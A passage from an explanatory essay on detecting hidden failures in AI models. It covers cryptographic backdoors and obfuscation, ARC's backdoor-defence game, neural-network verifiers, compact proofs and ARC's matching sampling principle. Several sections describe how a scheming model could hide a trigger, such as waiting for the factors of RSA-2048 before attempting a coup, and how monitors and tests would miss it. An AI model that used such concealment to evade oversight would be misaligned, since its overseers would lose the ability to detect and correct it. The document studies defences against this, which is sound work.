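*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which avoids the difficulty of carrying a hidden signal through many layers. The key is also the same change for every input, so anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can alter all the others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently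 find inputs that fool the main model even better than the firm's own inputs do. The key therefore gives the firm no special power, even though it stays hidden.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result without that weakness for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random weights, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The keyholder can then change any input greatly while barely changing the model's output. Without the key, no efficient method can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones only slightly better than by guessing.

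That advantage is at most about √(m/n), where the first layer turns n numbers into m, and the keyholder's power grows roughly as 2^(n/m). A small advantage and a powerful key therefore both require strong compression. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothes, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, even before including some factors that the formula omits, so the theorem guarantees little about the demonstration. In a separate test on single layers, the planted change moved the output by about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best changes that three other algorithms found moved it by 0.03 to 0.13. A backdoor that strong is no longer statistically undetectable, although Bogdanov and colleagues think that every practical test might still miss it.

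None of this yet covers large language models trained in the ordinary way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether, for general models, someone with full access can always be fooled. It also notes that some later constructions have no proof and have only withstood some defences in experiments.

### Obfuscated programs

Program obfuscation would extend the problem to almost any model. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The most relevant version here is the *indistinguishability obfuscator*. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated this way, no efficient analyst can tell which of the two it was.

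Obfuscation removes the information that mechanistic estimators rely on. For the network that computes the same function twice, an estimator gets the right answer only if it detects the repetition. Now take another program that always outputs 1 without computing anything, padded to the same size. After obfuscation, no efficient estimator can treat the two programs differently. The obfuscated program contains no explanation of why its output is always 1, so an analyst can only run it and study its behaviour.

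Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in that result have to contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor would therefore have good reason to be suspicious of the honest models as well as the backdoored ones.

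The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. The paper's greater concern is obfuscation in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot read most of what goes on inside trained networks. That concern is reasonable, but an algorithm may be able to read a network that people cannot. ARC's estimators are meant to use advice that no person could follow, so people's failure to read a network is only weak evidence that the estimators would fail too.

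### Averages that are hard to estimate

Even when nobody has disguised anything, no efficient method can be accurate for every program unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. The Alignment Research Center points out in its 2024 essay that accurately estimating the average output of an efficiently computable function is at least *NP-hard*. An efficient method for doing so would therefore also solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, including deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

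If no setting of a Boolean formula's 100 variables satisfies it, its average over all settings is exactly zero. If even one does, the average is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An estimator that was always right to within a factor of two would have to answer zero in the first case and something above zero in the second, so it would decide whether the formula can be satisfied. A few tens of thousands of random settings are enough to estimate the average to within one percentage point. Estimating it to within a factor of two is hard when the average is very small, as catastrophe probabilities should be.

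This is a statement about the worst case, and using a formula's structure can still improve an estimate a great deal. Take the formula with 100 clauses, for which assuming independence gives 1.6 in a million. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of the clauses, and making it true satisfies all of them. Half of all settings make it true, leaving only 80 clauses to satisfy. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 11.5 in a million, seven times as high. ARC gives several refinements of this kind, but none is guaranteed to work on a formula that someone has chosen to defeat it.

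Matolcsi gives the everyday example of sending ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that its reply is at least 100 words long and ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because a reply could drift into a story with that ending in so many unlikely ways. ARC's usual answer is that the estimator needs only as much information as the model has. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi could not explain what that means for a probability the model never needed to represent. NP-hardness doesn't settle the dispute, because a trained model is neither an arbitrary formula nor a random one.

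### The backdoor-defence game

Instead of judging a whole model in advance, an auditor may only need to recognise a trigger when the model receives it, then block the answer or hand the decision to a person. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of defence. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed one, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. It works if the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the defender's, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make larger changes.

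Christiano and colleagues define a game, in which every function answers 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an original function from some class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
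4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs. In ARC's analogy, the original function is a model that behaves well everywhere, the backdoored function is a schemer, and the trigger is an input on which the schemer would act.

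The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they would pick two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess. The attacker must also choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could choose one that already gives an odd answer there, then "backdoor" it by moving the odd answer to another input.

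When the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the size of the class, measured by its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest possible chance of error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, until it reaches the one half that guessing would give. With a VC dimension of a billion, the defender can be confident only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in a billion.

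A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the defender can use larger samples, which give better predictions. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict what the answer to the given input should be. A sample of that size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. For a VC dimension of a billion and an ε of 10⁻¹², each sample contains 200 billion inputs, and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

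At the other extreme, suppose ε is 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The attacker can choose d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible, make them equally likely, and change one answer. The other answers contain no information about that one, so even a perfect learner could not detect the change.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so no real defender could use it. With efficient methods, the results are mixed:

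| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| All logic circuits of moderate size | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist |

In the negative result, the attacker changes the answer to a single input out of 2ⁿ, and an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess, even when given that input. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random, so one wrong answer doesn't stand out, and the obfuscation hides where the attacker made the change. Logic circuits can do essentially anything that neural networks can, so if the assumptions hold, no efficient defence can work for every network either.

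The result for decision trees is the most encouraging for ARC's approach, because the defender wins by looking at how the tree reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, and the backdoored tree may differ from it on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If both trees answered the trigger in fewer than 30 questions, they would disagree on more inputs than allowed, so at least one needs 30 or more. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions.

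Something similar might work for other models, by looking for internal activity that would be very unusual on a random input. But Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the simplest version of this. It agrees with a harmless formula on every input except one, yet on random inputs each of its components receives every possible combination of signals with probability at least 1/8, so the trigger doesn't look unusual at any single component. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a component that is active on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of variables. A defender may therefore need to find the right way to write a model before they can detect its failures, much as splitting needs the right description of a physical system.

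None of the positive results cover a schemer's trigger, because it isn't random. Christiano and colleagues call this the flaw in their analogy. A schemer acts on inputs it reasons are safe opportunities, and that choice can depend on what the defender can check. Voting among newly trained models avoids a trigger placed by chance, but if ordinary training produced one schemer, training several more models on its answers may reproduce the behaviour. ARC expects methods like the one for decision trees to transfer better, because the reasoning a model uses to conclude that it is not in training should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. However, ARC has few examples of such methods.

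ARC suggests several changes to the game that might bring it closer to scheming. For instance, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or have only limited computing power. The defender could also watch the attacker at work, as developers can watch training. In the proof about logic circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

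### The factors of RSA-2048

Obfuscation is unnecessary if the trigger is an input that testers cannot produce. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can check the primes in a moment by multiplying them, but no publicly known method can find them. In an example credited to Paul Christiano, Matolcsi describes a model that behaves well until it sees the two factors and then attempts a coup. The coup could still happen after testing, because humanity will probably one day have enough computing power to factor the number.

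There are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right length, so a tester who guesses at random has about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of finding a factor. Generating inputs more cleverly cannot help much, because a program that produced the factors once in every trillion attempts would factor RSA-2048 if it were run a few trillion times. So if 10³⁰ attempts are not enough to factor the number, the program produces the factors less than about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

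An estimator could therefore be perfectly accurate on every distribution that anyone can sample and still give the model an excellent score. Suppose, as before, that a benign model has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of causing a catastrophe by accident. A schemer's additional 10⁻³⁰ would raise that by one part in ten billion. Matolcsi adds that training the model to lower the estimate would not remove the plan, because such a small signal would be lost in the noise. But once somebody publishes the factors, the probability of catastrophe on real inputs could rise to nearly one.

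In a footnote to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the distribution need not be one anybody can sample. ARC plans to search for a distribution on which the model's estimated probability of catastrophe is high, then train the model to lower that probability. It wants the search to include distributions that are intractable to sample, so that developers can train this behaviour out of the model without factoring the number.

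"Two primes whose product is RSA-2048" describes a distribution exactly, even though nobody can sample from it. If an estimator found that the model multiplies two numbers, compares the product with RSA-2048 and starts the coup when they match, it could conclude that the probability of catastrophe on this distribution is close to one without knowing the primes. But a person or search procedure would first have to come up with the right description, and nobody could check the estimate by sampling. If the weights were also obfuscated, the description might be impossible to find.

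ARC's formal goal leaves out this idea. The goal is an estimator that, given suitable advice about a network, takes no longer than n random runs of the network and is at least as accurate as their average. In the formal statement, the inputs are random bit strings, all equally likely, instead of coming from the distribution that was meant for finding the model's failures.

In another footnote, ARC explains that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, and that the network can include this generator as its first part. This works for pictures but not for the factors of RSA-2048, because a generator that turned random bits into the factors would itself be a way of factoring the number. Someone also has to choose the generator, and a developer who doesn't know which input triggers the failure has no reason to choose a generator that produces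 it.

The required accuracy doesn't ensure that an estimator will detect rare failures. If the failure probability is p, the average of n random runs has a typical error of about √(p/n). An estimator that always returns zero has an error of p, which is smaller than √(p/n) whenever p is below 1/n. It would therefore meet the accuracy standard for every failure too rare for sampling to find. ARC acknowledges that matching sampling is a modest goal, but hopes that an estimator which can do so on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the formal statement.

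The statement lets the estimator's task vary with a context, such as an opening part of the input, but the context is also random, and the estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC writes that accuracy for every context is "too much to ask for". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent who can choose the context, just as the positive results of the game don't cover one who can choose the trigger.

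Matolcsi thinks this leads back to ARC's original problem of extracting what a model knows. A schemer's expectation of when the factors will appear is part of its planning on one occasion, so estimating probabilities over a distribution of inputs seems an odd way to extract it. Checking inputs as they arrive avoids this difficulty, because the monitor can see the factors on the day of the coup.

### Who could hide a failure like this

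These theorems show what a capable constructor could do, but they reveal little about what gradient descent does. In both main results about auditors with full access, the constructor has to choose the random numbers. A developer who generates them honestly has only a negligible chance of getting a backdoored network. The harm also depends on someone later using the key, and ordinary training doesn't give anyone a key.

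Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what training can hide. Suppose an attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels on the training examples. If training installs the rule, anyone with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover it, so training can't feasibly install a rule that is too hard to learn.

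Kaneko's experiments on four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, fit this. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When learning the secret would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and an attacker can make those very scarce. It also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly, chooses the random numbers, or designs the training inputs around a secret. Even so, given the theorem, gradient descent on ordinary data is unlikely to produce a trigger rule with cryptographic protection, because it would have to learn a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from such data.

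The RSA-2048 model doesn't need that protection. Its rule is short and public, and a defender could know it and still be unable to produce the trigger. A model that can multiply, or use a calculator, could adopt the rule by reasoning about its situation, with no example of it in training. The gap between tested and later inputs therefore looks like a more realistic hiding place for a schemer than the weights. Strong hiding in the weights is a more serious concern when a person, or an AI system that writes training code, can tamper with training.

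Physical systems also contain behaviour that nobody can find efficiently. A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions, and finding its lowest-energy arrangement is NP-hard in general. Physicists can still estimate how such a magnet will usually behave, because the magnet doesn't easily reach that arrangement either. Estimates of usual behaviour also work for Bogdanov and colleagues' honest networks, even though these contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output. Nobody has a key to those pairs, and no efficient method can find them, so random inputs will practically never include one.

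Nothing in either case selected the hidden behaviour for the harm it could do or arranged for it to happen later. By contrast, a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving would have chosen that trigger because its developers cannot produce the factors and somebody eventually will.

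## Bounds that hold wherever the failure lies

Testers cannot trigger a failure that occurs only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because they cannot produce the factors. But a proof that the model behaves well on every possible input would cover that input without anyone having to produce it. This is the most direct answer to the objection about adversarially placed failures, because if developers can prove that a model never fails on a stated set of inputs, the proof holds even if someone tried to hide a failure there.

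A worst-case guarantee is stricter than a low failure rate, since a single bad input refutes it, but it can be much easier to check.

### A failure in one neuron

Many neural networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with only one such neuron:

f(x) = 10⁷ · ReLU(x − (1 − 10⁻⁷)), for x between 0 and 1.

The output is zero unless x is within a ten-millionth of 1, where the output climbs steeply to 1. Suppose any output above zero is a failure. A tester who tries 100,000 random values of x has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

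Interval arithmetic finds the danger without trying any values. It starts from the range of possible inputs and works out the range after each step:

1. x is between 0 and 1, so x − (1 − 10⁻⁷) is between about −1 and 10⁻⁷.
2. ReLU turns the negative part into zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 10⁻⁷.
3. Multiplying by 10⁷ gives a range from 0 to 1.

If the climb were a thousand times narrower and steeper, a tester would need a thousand times as many samples, but interval arithmetic would still take three steps.

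The ranges from interval arithmetic can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range from 0 to 1. It then gives the difference a range from −1 to 1, because it does not record that both neurons have the same input.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) layer-by-layer estimate goes wrong for the same reason when a network computes the same function twice, but it can be too high or too low, and an adversary would make it too low. Interval arithmetic allows for every combination of values, even impossible ones, so an adversary can make its bound too loose to be useful but can't make it false.

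A useless bound is easy to produce. With w = 10⁻⁷, three neurons can place a narrow spike in the middle of the range:

10⁷ · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5 − w) + ReLU(x − 0.5 − 2w)].

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within an interval two ten-millionths wide. Interval arithmetic bounds its output between about −10 million and 10 million. It gives the same range when w is zero, even though the three terms then cancel and there is no spike.

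### How verifiers tighten the bounds

Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove such bounds, and they have two main ways to tighten them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how both work in α,β-CROWN, the leading tool.

The first is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. If a neuron's input x is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

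λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Because both limits are still written in terms of x, later layers can cancel terms that came from the same input. For the two identical neurons, the upper limit is (x + 1)/2. With λ = 1/2, the lower limit is x/2, so the difference between the neurons is at most 1/2. That halves the error. With λ = 0, the formula does no better than plain intervals, so the tool searches for the values of λ that give the tightest bound.

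The second way, branch and bound, splits the inputs into cases. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, and if it is positive, both output x. The difference is 0 in either case, so the bound is now exact. For the spike, four cases are enough. The output is 0 before and after the spike, and ranges from 0 to 1 on the two slopes.

Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check. Exact verification is NP-hard, so tools work to a time limit and return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". The RSA-2048 model would probably get "unknown", because no tool could find the factors and, since the factors exist, no correct tool could certify the model. A developer who releases only models with a proof would therefore not release it.

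Imprecise bounds get much worse in deeper networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the formulas with plain intervals, and the bounds remained valid. The bounds barely changed on the smallest of three image classifiers from a standard test set, but they changed by up to about 6 on a deeper one and by almost 800 on the deepest.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second by solving 3,108.

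These are some of the problems:

| Network | Parameters | Input set | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A region of possible positions and motions | The drone returns to a stable state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges for five flight measurements | The advice to the pilot follows a given rule |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | All images within 1/255 of a given one in every colour value | The label is correct |
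| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Images that differ from a given one in anything from one pixel to all of them | The label stays the same |

The range of sizes was the same a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a problem about a huge network can be easy if only one pixel varies. The aircraft networks have just 300 neurons each, but some proofs about them originally took days, and the competition now allows about two minutes.

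Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. One classifier of small photographs in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the test images that the label is right and stays right when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a proven accuracy of 35% for changes of that size.

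The verifiers themselves can have bugs, and the competition checks for these with adversarially placed failures. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains problems with counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. A tool that "proves" one of these networks safe must have a bug. Over the whole main track, the organisers counted one result from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked a counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

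A subtler problem is that many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Their proofs therefore don't cover failures that appear only because of rounding, and an adversary who knew this could in principle plant such a failure.

### Using knowledge of the mechanism

*Compact proofs*, unlike general verifiers, start from knowledge of how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, then worked out how the models do it. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

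Gross and colleagues used this to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy:

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each one fully | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what each path does | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Each model also contains small leftover effects that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Suppose there are 10,000 leftover effects, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key challenge for the method.

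They prove that, for any possible weights, their calculation never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy, averaged over inputs. Unlike a typical-case estimate, this guarantee holds even if a saboteur chose the weights with full knowledge of the method. The saboteur could lower the figure but not raise it above the true accuracy.

However, the bounds are much too loose to rule out catastrophic failures. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows failures on about 790,000 inputs, while the models actually fail on about 13,000. Proving a failure rate below one in a billion would require an almost complete explanation of a much larger model. Later work has extended compact proofs to modular addition and related tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies having to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle, and explores whether crosscoders, which are trained to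 find features shared across a model's layers, could help.

### What has to be specified first

A proof covers only the inputs in the stated set, so an adversary can still put a failure just outside that set. Suppose an image classifier has a backdoor triggered by a white patch in the corner. A proof that small changes to pixels cannot alter the label would not cover the patch, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

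Choosing the set is harder for text than for images or flight measurements. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small networks that detect whether a user is asking for medical advice or asking if they are talking to a robot. To describe "all sentences that mean the same as this one", its designers generated paraphrases, had a language model turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase the designers did not generate may be outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

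If developers included all possible text to avoid the problem, the property would probably be false. A useful assistant can translate, quote and continue text, so some prompt will almost certainly get it to write something dangerous, even if no user ever sends that prompt. The number of prompts, about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ of 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, is not itself an obstacle, since intervals can cover infinitely many inputs.

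The definition of catastrophe causes a similar difficulty. ARC would use another AI model as the detector, and a proof would then have to cover both models together. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless answer on even one input, the statement "the detector never flags anything" is false, and the worst-case guarantee fails. An estimate can still be useful if such false alarms are rare enough.

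*BEAVER* (2025) proves something narrower, computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a single prompt has a given property. It explores possible answers and adds up their probabilities. If answers with a total probability of 97% are safe, 1% are unsafe and 2% are unexplored, the chance of an unsafe answer is between 1% and 3%. The bounds hold wherever the unsafe answers are, but only for that prompt. To prove that the chance is below one in a billion, the program would have to leave less than a billionth of the probability unexplored.

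Another narrower target is the tools researchers use to interpret a model. Researchers often train a second network to imitate one layer using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how a network like this can mislead an auditor. In its example, the labels for a request about growing a pathogen concern disease, but when the user swaps in a synonym, the labels concern workplace culture.

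Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates when words are replaced by synonyms. On GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one stand-in with the bound in its training objective cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

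Verifiers cannot yet follow text through a whole model, so even for this result Ladner and Althoff covered only the region between the internal activations that a set of reworded sentences produced at each layer. The result does not cover a sentence that produces activations outside that region. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certifying each block of a transformer separately, in the hope that the certificates can eventually be combined into a statement about the whole model.

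### Renormalisation

Physicists have a well-developed theory of which details a coarse model can safely discard. *Renormalisation* is a family of methods for describing a system at larger and larger scales. At each step, the physicist averages over the finest details, then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the new description still gives the right large-scale behaviour.

A simple model of a magnet is a chain of atoms that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Let c be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. If a physicist averages over every second atom, the rest form a chain of the same kind, with correlation

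c′ = c².

Repeating the step from 0.76 gives 0.58, 0.33, 0.11, 0.012 and 0.00015. After five rounds, the remaining atoms were originally 32 places apart and are almost independent. A physicist interested in that scale can ignore the forces between neighbours.

Physicists call an influence *irrelevant* if it shrinks from one step to the next, and *relevant* if it grows. A weak magnetic field is relevant because it pushes every atom the same way and the pushes add up. A system has *separation of scales* when the irrelevant details cannot noticeably affect its large-scale behaviour.

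If an influence halves at every step, then after 20 steps it is about a million times weaker. An adversary who wanted to change the large-scale behaviour by a given amount would have to change the details by about a million times that amount, which should be easy to notice. Vaintrob's distinction between assumptions that survive small changes and assumptions that don't rests on a similar idea.

Vaintrob also co-wrote *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which proposes bringing these methods to neural networks. It calls for tools that describe a network at an adjustable level of detail and bound the effect of whatever they leave out. Some existing tools already behave a little like this. A sparse autoencoder, one of the stand-ins that Ladner and Althoff tested, might have a single feature for scientists when it is small,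 and separate features for Einstein and Turing when it is larger.

The plan's two main parts are a toy model, in which researchers know the true hierarchy of features and can check whether a method recovers it, and a general tool for real networks. Greenspan and colleagues leave both for future work. They can point to theoretical results, such as a full description of how certain infinitely wide networks behave, and to signs that many internal directions in real networks are unimportant. They do not prove a bound on the discarded detail of any trained model.

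They acknowledge that nobody knows the right notion of scale for a neural network, whereas in physics scale usually means distance or energy. Even in physics, many ways of averaging do not separate scales. They also warn that *dangerously irrelevant* features shrink at each step but still affect the large-scale behaviour.

### Separation of scales in a selected network

Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, given the coarse description, changes in the discarded details cannot move a chosen quantity by more than a set amount. In a footnote, they say that a strict bound would be ideal, but that they think a probabilistic version is more reasonably achievable.

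That difference is decisive against a backdoor. The one-neuron network satisfies a strong probabilistic statement, because a description that leaves out the neuron gives exactly the right output with a probability of 99.99999%. But on the remaining inputs, the neuron's output can reach 1. Its average output is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and its variance is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a method that discards directions with little variation would discard it. A trigger that appears on one input in a billion would be even harder to distinguish from noise.

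There is also less reason to expect separation of scales in a network than in a magnet. Atoms mostly affect their neighbours, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread. In many networks, any neuron in one layer can affect any neuron in the next, and training can make that connection arbitrarily strong. If each layer can double a disturbance, 20 layers can make it about a million times larger. A saboteur who builds a backdoor needs a tiny feature with a huge effect, which separation of scales rules out. Assuming separation of scales in a suspect model therefore means assuming that it has no such backdoor.

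Developers could instead check that no layer enlarges a disturbance. If they can prove this from the weights, the effect of discarding a small detail stays small all the way to the output, whoever chose the weights. The one-neuron network would fail this check because of the factor of 10⁷.

A physics-style coarse description can give a worst-case guarantee if it includes a proven limit on the effect of everything it leaves out. Interval arithmetic, for example, keeps only two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound, which hold for every input in the set. Renormalisation might help identify better quantities to keep, so that less is left out. Physicists usually ignore the omitted details because they average out in a typical system, but that reasoning does not cover the worst case.

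Honest networks currently get loose bounds too, so a developer who rejected every model without a proof would reject nearly all of them. Training for tighter bounds may help, and it is safer than training against an ordinary estimate, because a correct worst-case bound covers every input in the stated set, including any to which training could move a failure. Training could still move failures outside the set, and for language models, many possible inputs may lie outside it.

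## Estimates that use the record of training

Developers who cannot get a worst-case proof could instead go on estimating, but give the estimator a record of how they selected the model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced this idea in its 2024 essay, using the logical formula with 100 clauses. Treating the clauses as independent gives a figure that is right on average for random formulas but badly wrong for a formula in which making the first variable true satisfies every clause. Now suppose the analyst knows that someone drew the formula at random from those with exactly this property. If the first variable is true, the formula holds. If it is false, each clause depends on its other two variables and holds with probability 3/4. The estimate is now

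1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1/2,

which is right on average over the formulas that this person could have drawn. The formula is an extreme member of the class of all formulas but a typical member of the smaller class. Winer describes ARC's strategy in these terms in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones.

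### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the idea as a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator with the right advice about a model's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as a tester who runs the model on random inputs for the same amount of time.

A mechanistic estimator may run the model, but it may not assume that untested inputs would give similar results. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, since it has no argument that the untested inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the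 advice can supply.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that a naive estimate can be wrong because of structure, which advice can describe, or because of chance, which the estimator can measure. For example, a naive calculation might give an average output of 50% for a circuit with 100 input bits when the true figure is 49%. This could be because only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the advice identifies those ten bits, the estimator can try every combination and get the exact answer. A tester without that advice needs about 10,000 random runs to detect the difference.

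If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can try half of the combinations and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Gains this small are why ARC's general goal is only to match sampling.

In symbols, M is a network architecture, θ its parameters, x a random input and c a random context, such as the opening of a prompt. For every M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is advice π, at most about as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε, G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and

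E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of 1/ε² random runs. The advice could contain the answer if there were no context, but the context usually creates too many possible answers to list, so the advice has to describe something more general.

This version guarantees only that good advice exists, and developers also need to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version:

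1. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that,
2. for every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters T(s), there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into advice E(s) and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, such that,
3. for every tolerance ε, G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x M_{T(s)}(c, x)].

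The seed stands for every random choice in training, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Since E gets the same seed, it can follow training step by step and add to the advice as structure forms in the weights. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the developer needs twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

A single estimator has to work for every training algorithm, including one that searches for the worst possible parameters. The explaining algorithm can differ for each training algorithm, so whoever writes it may need to know how the training worked. The accuracy is averaged over seeds, so the estimate for a particular model could still be far off.

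### Advice that nobody can check

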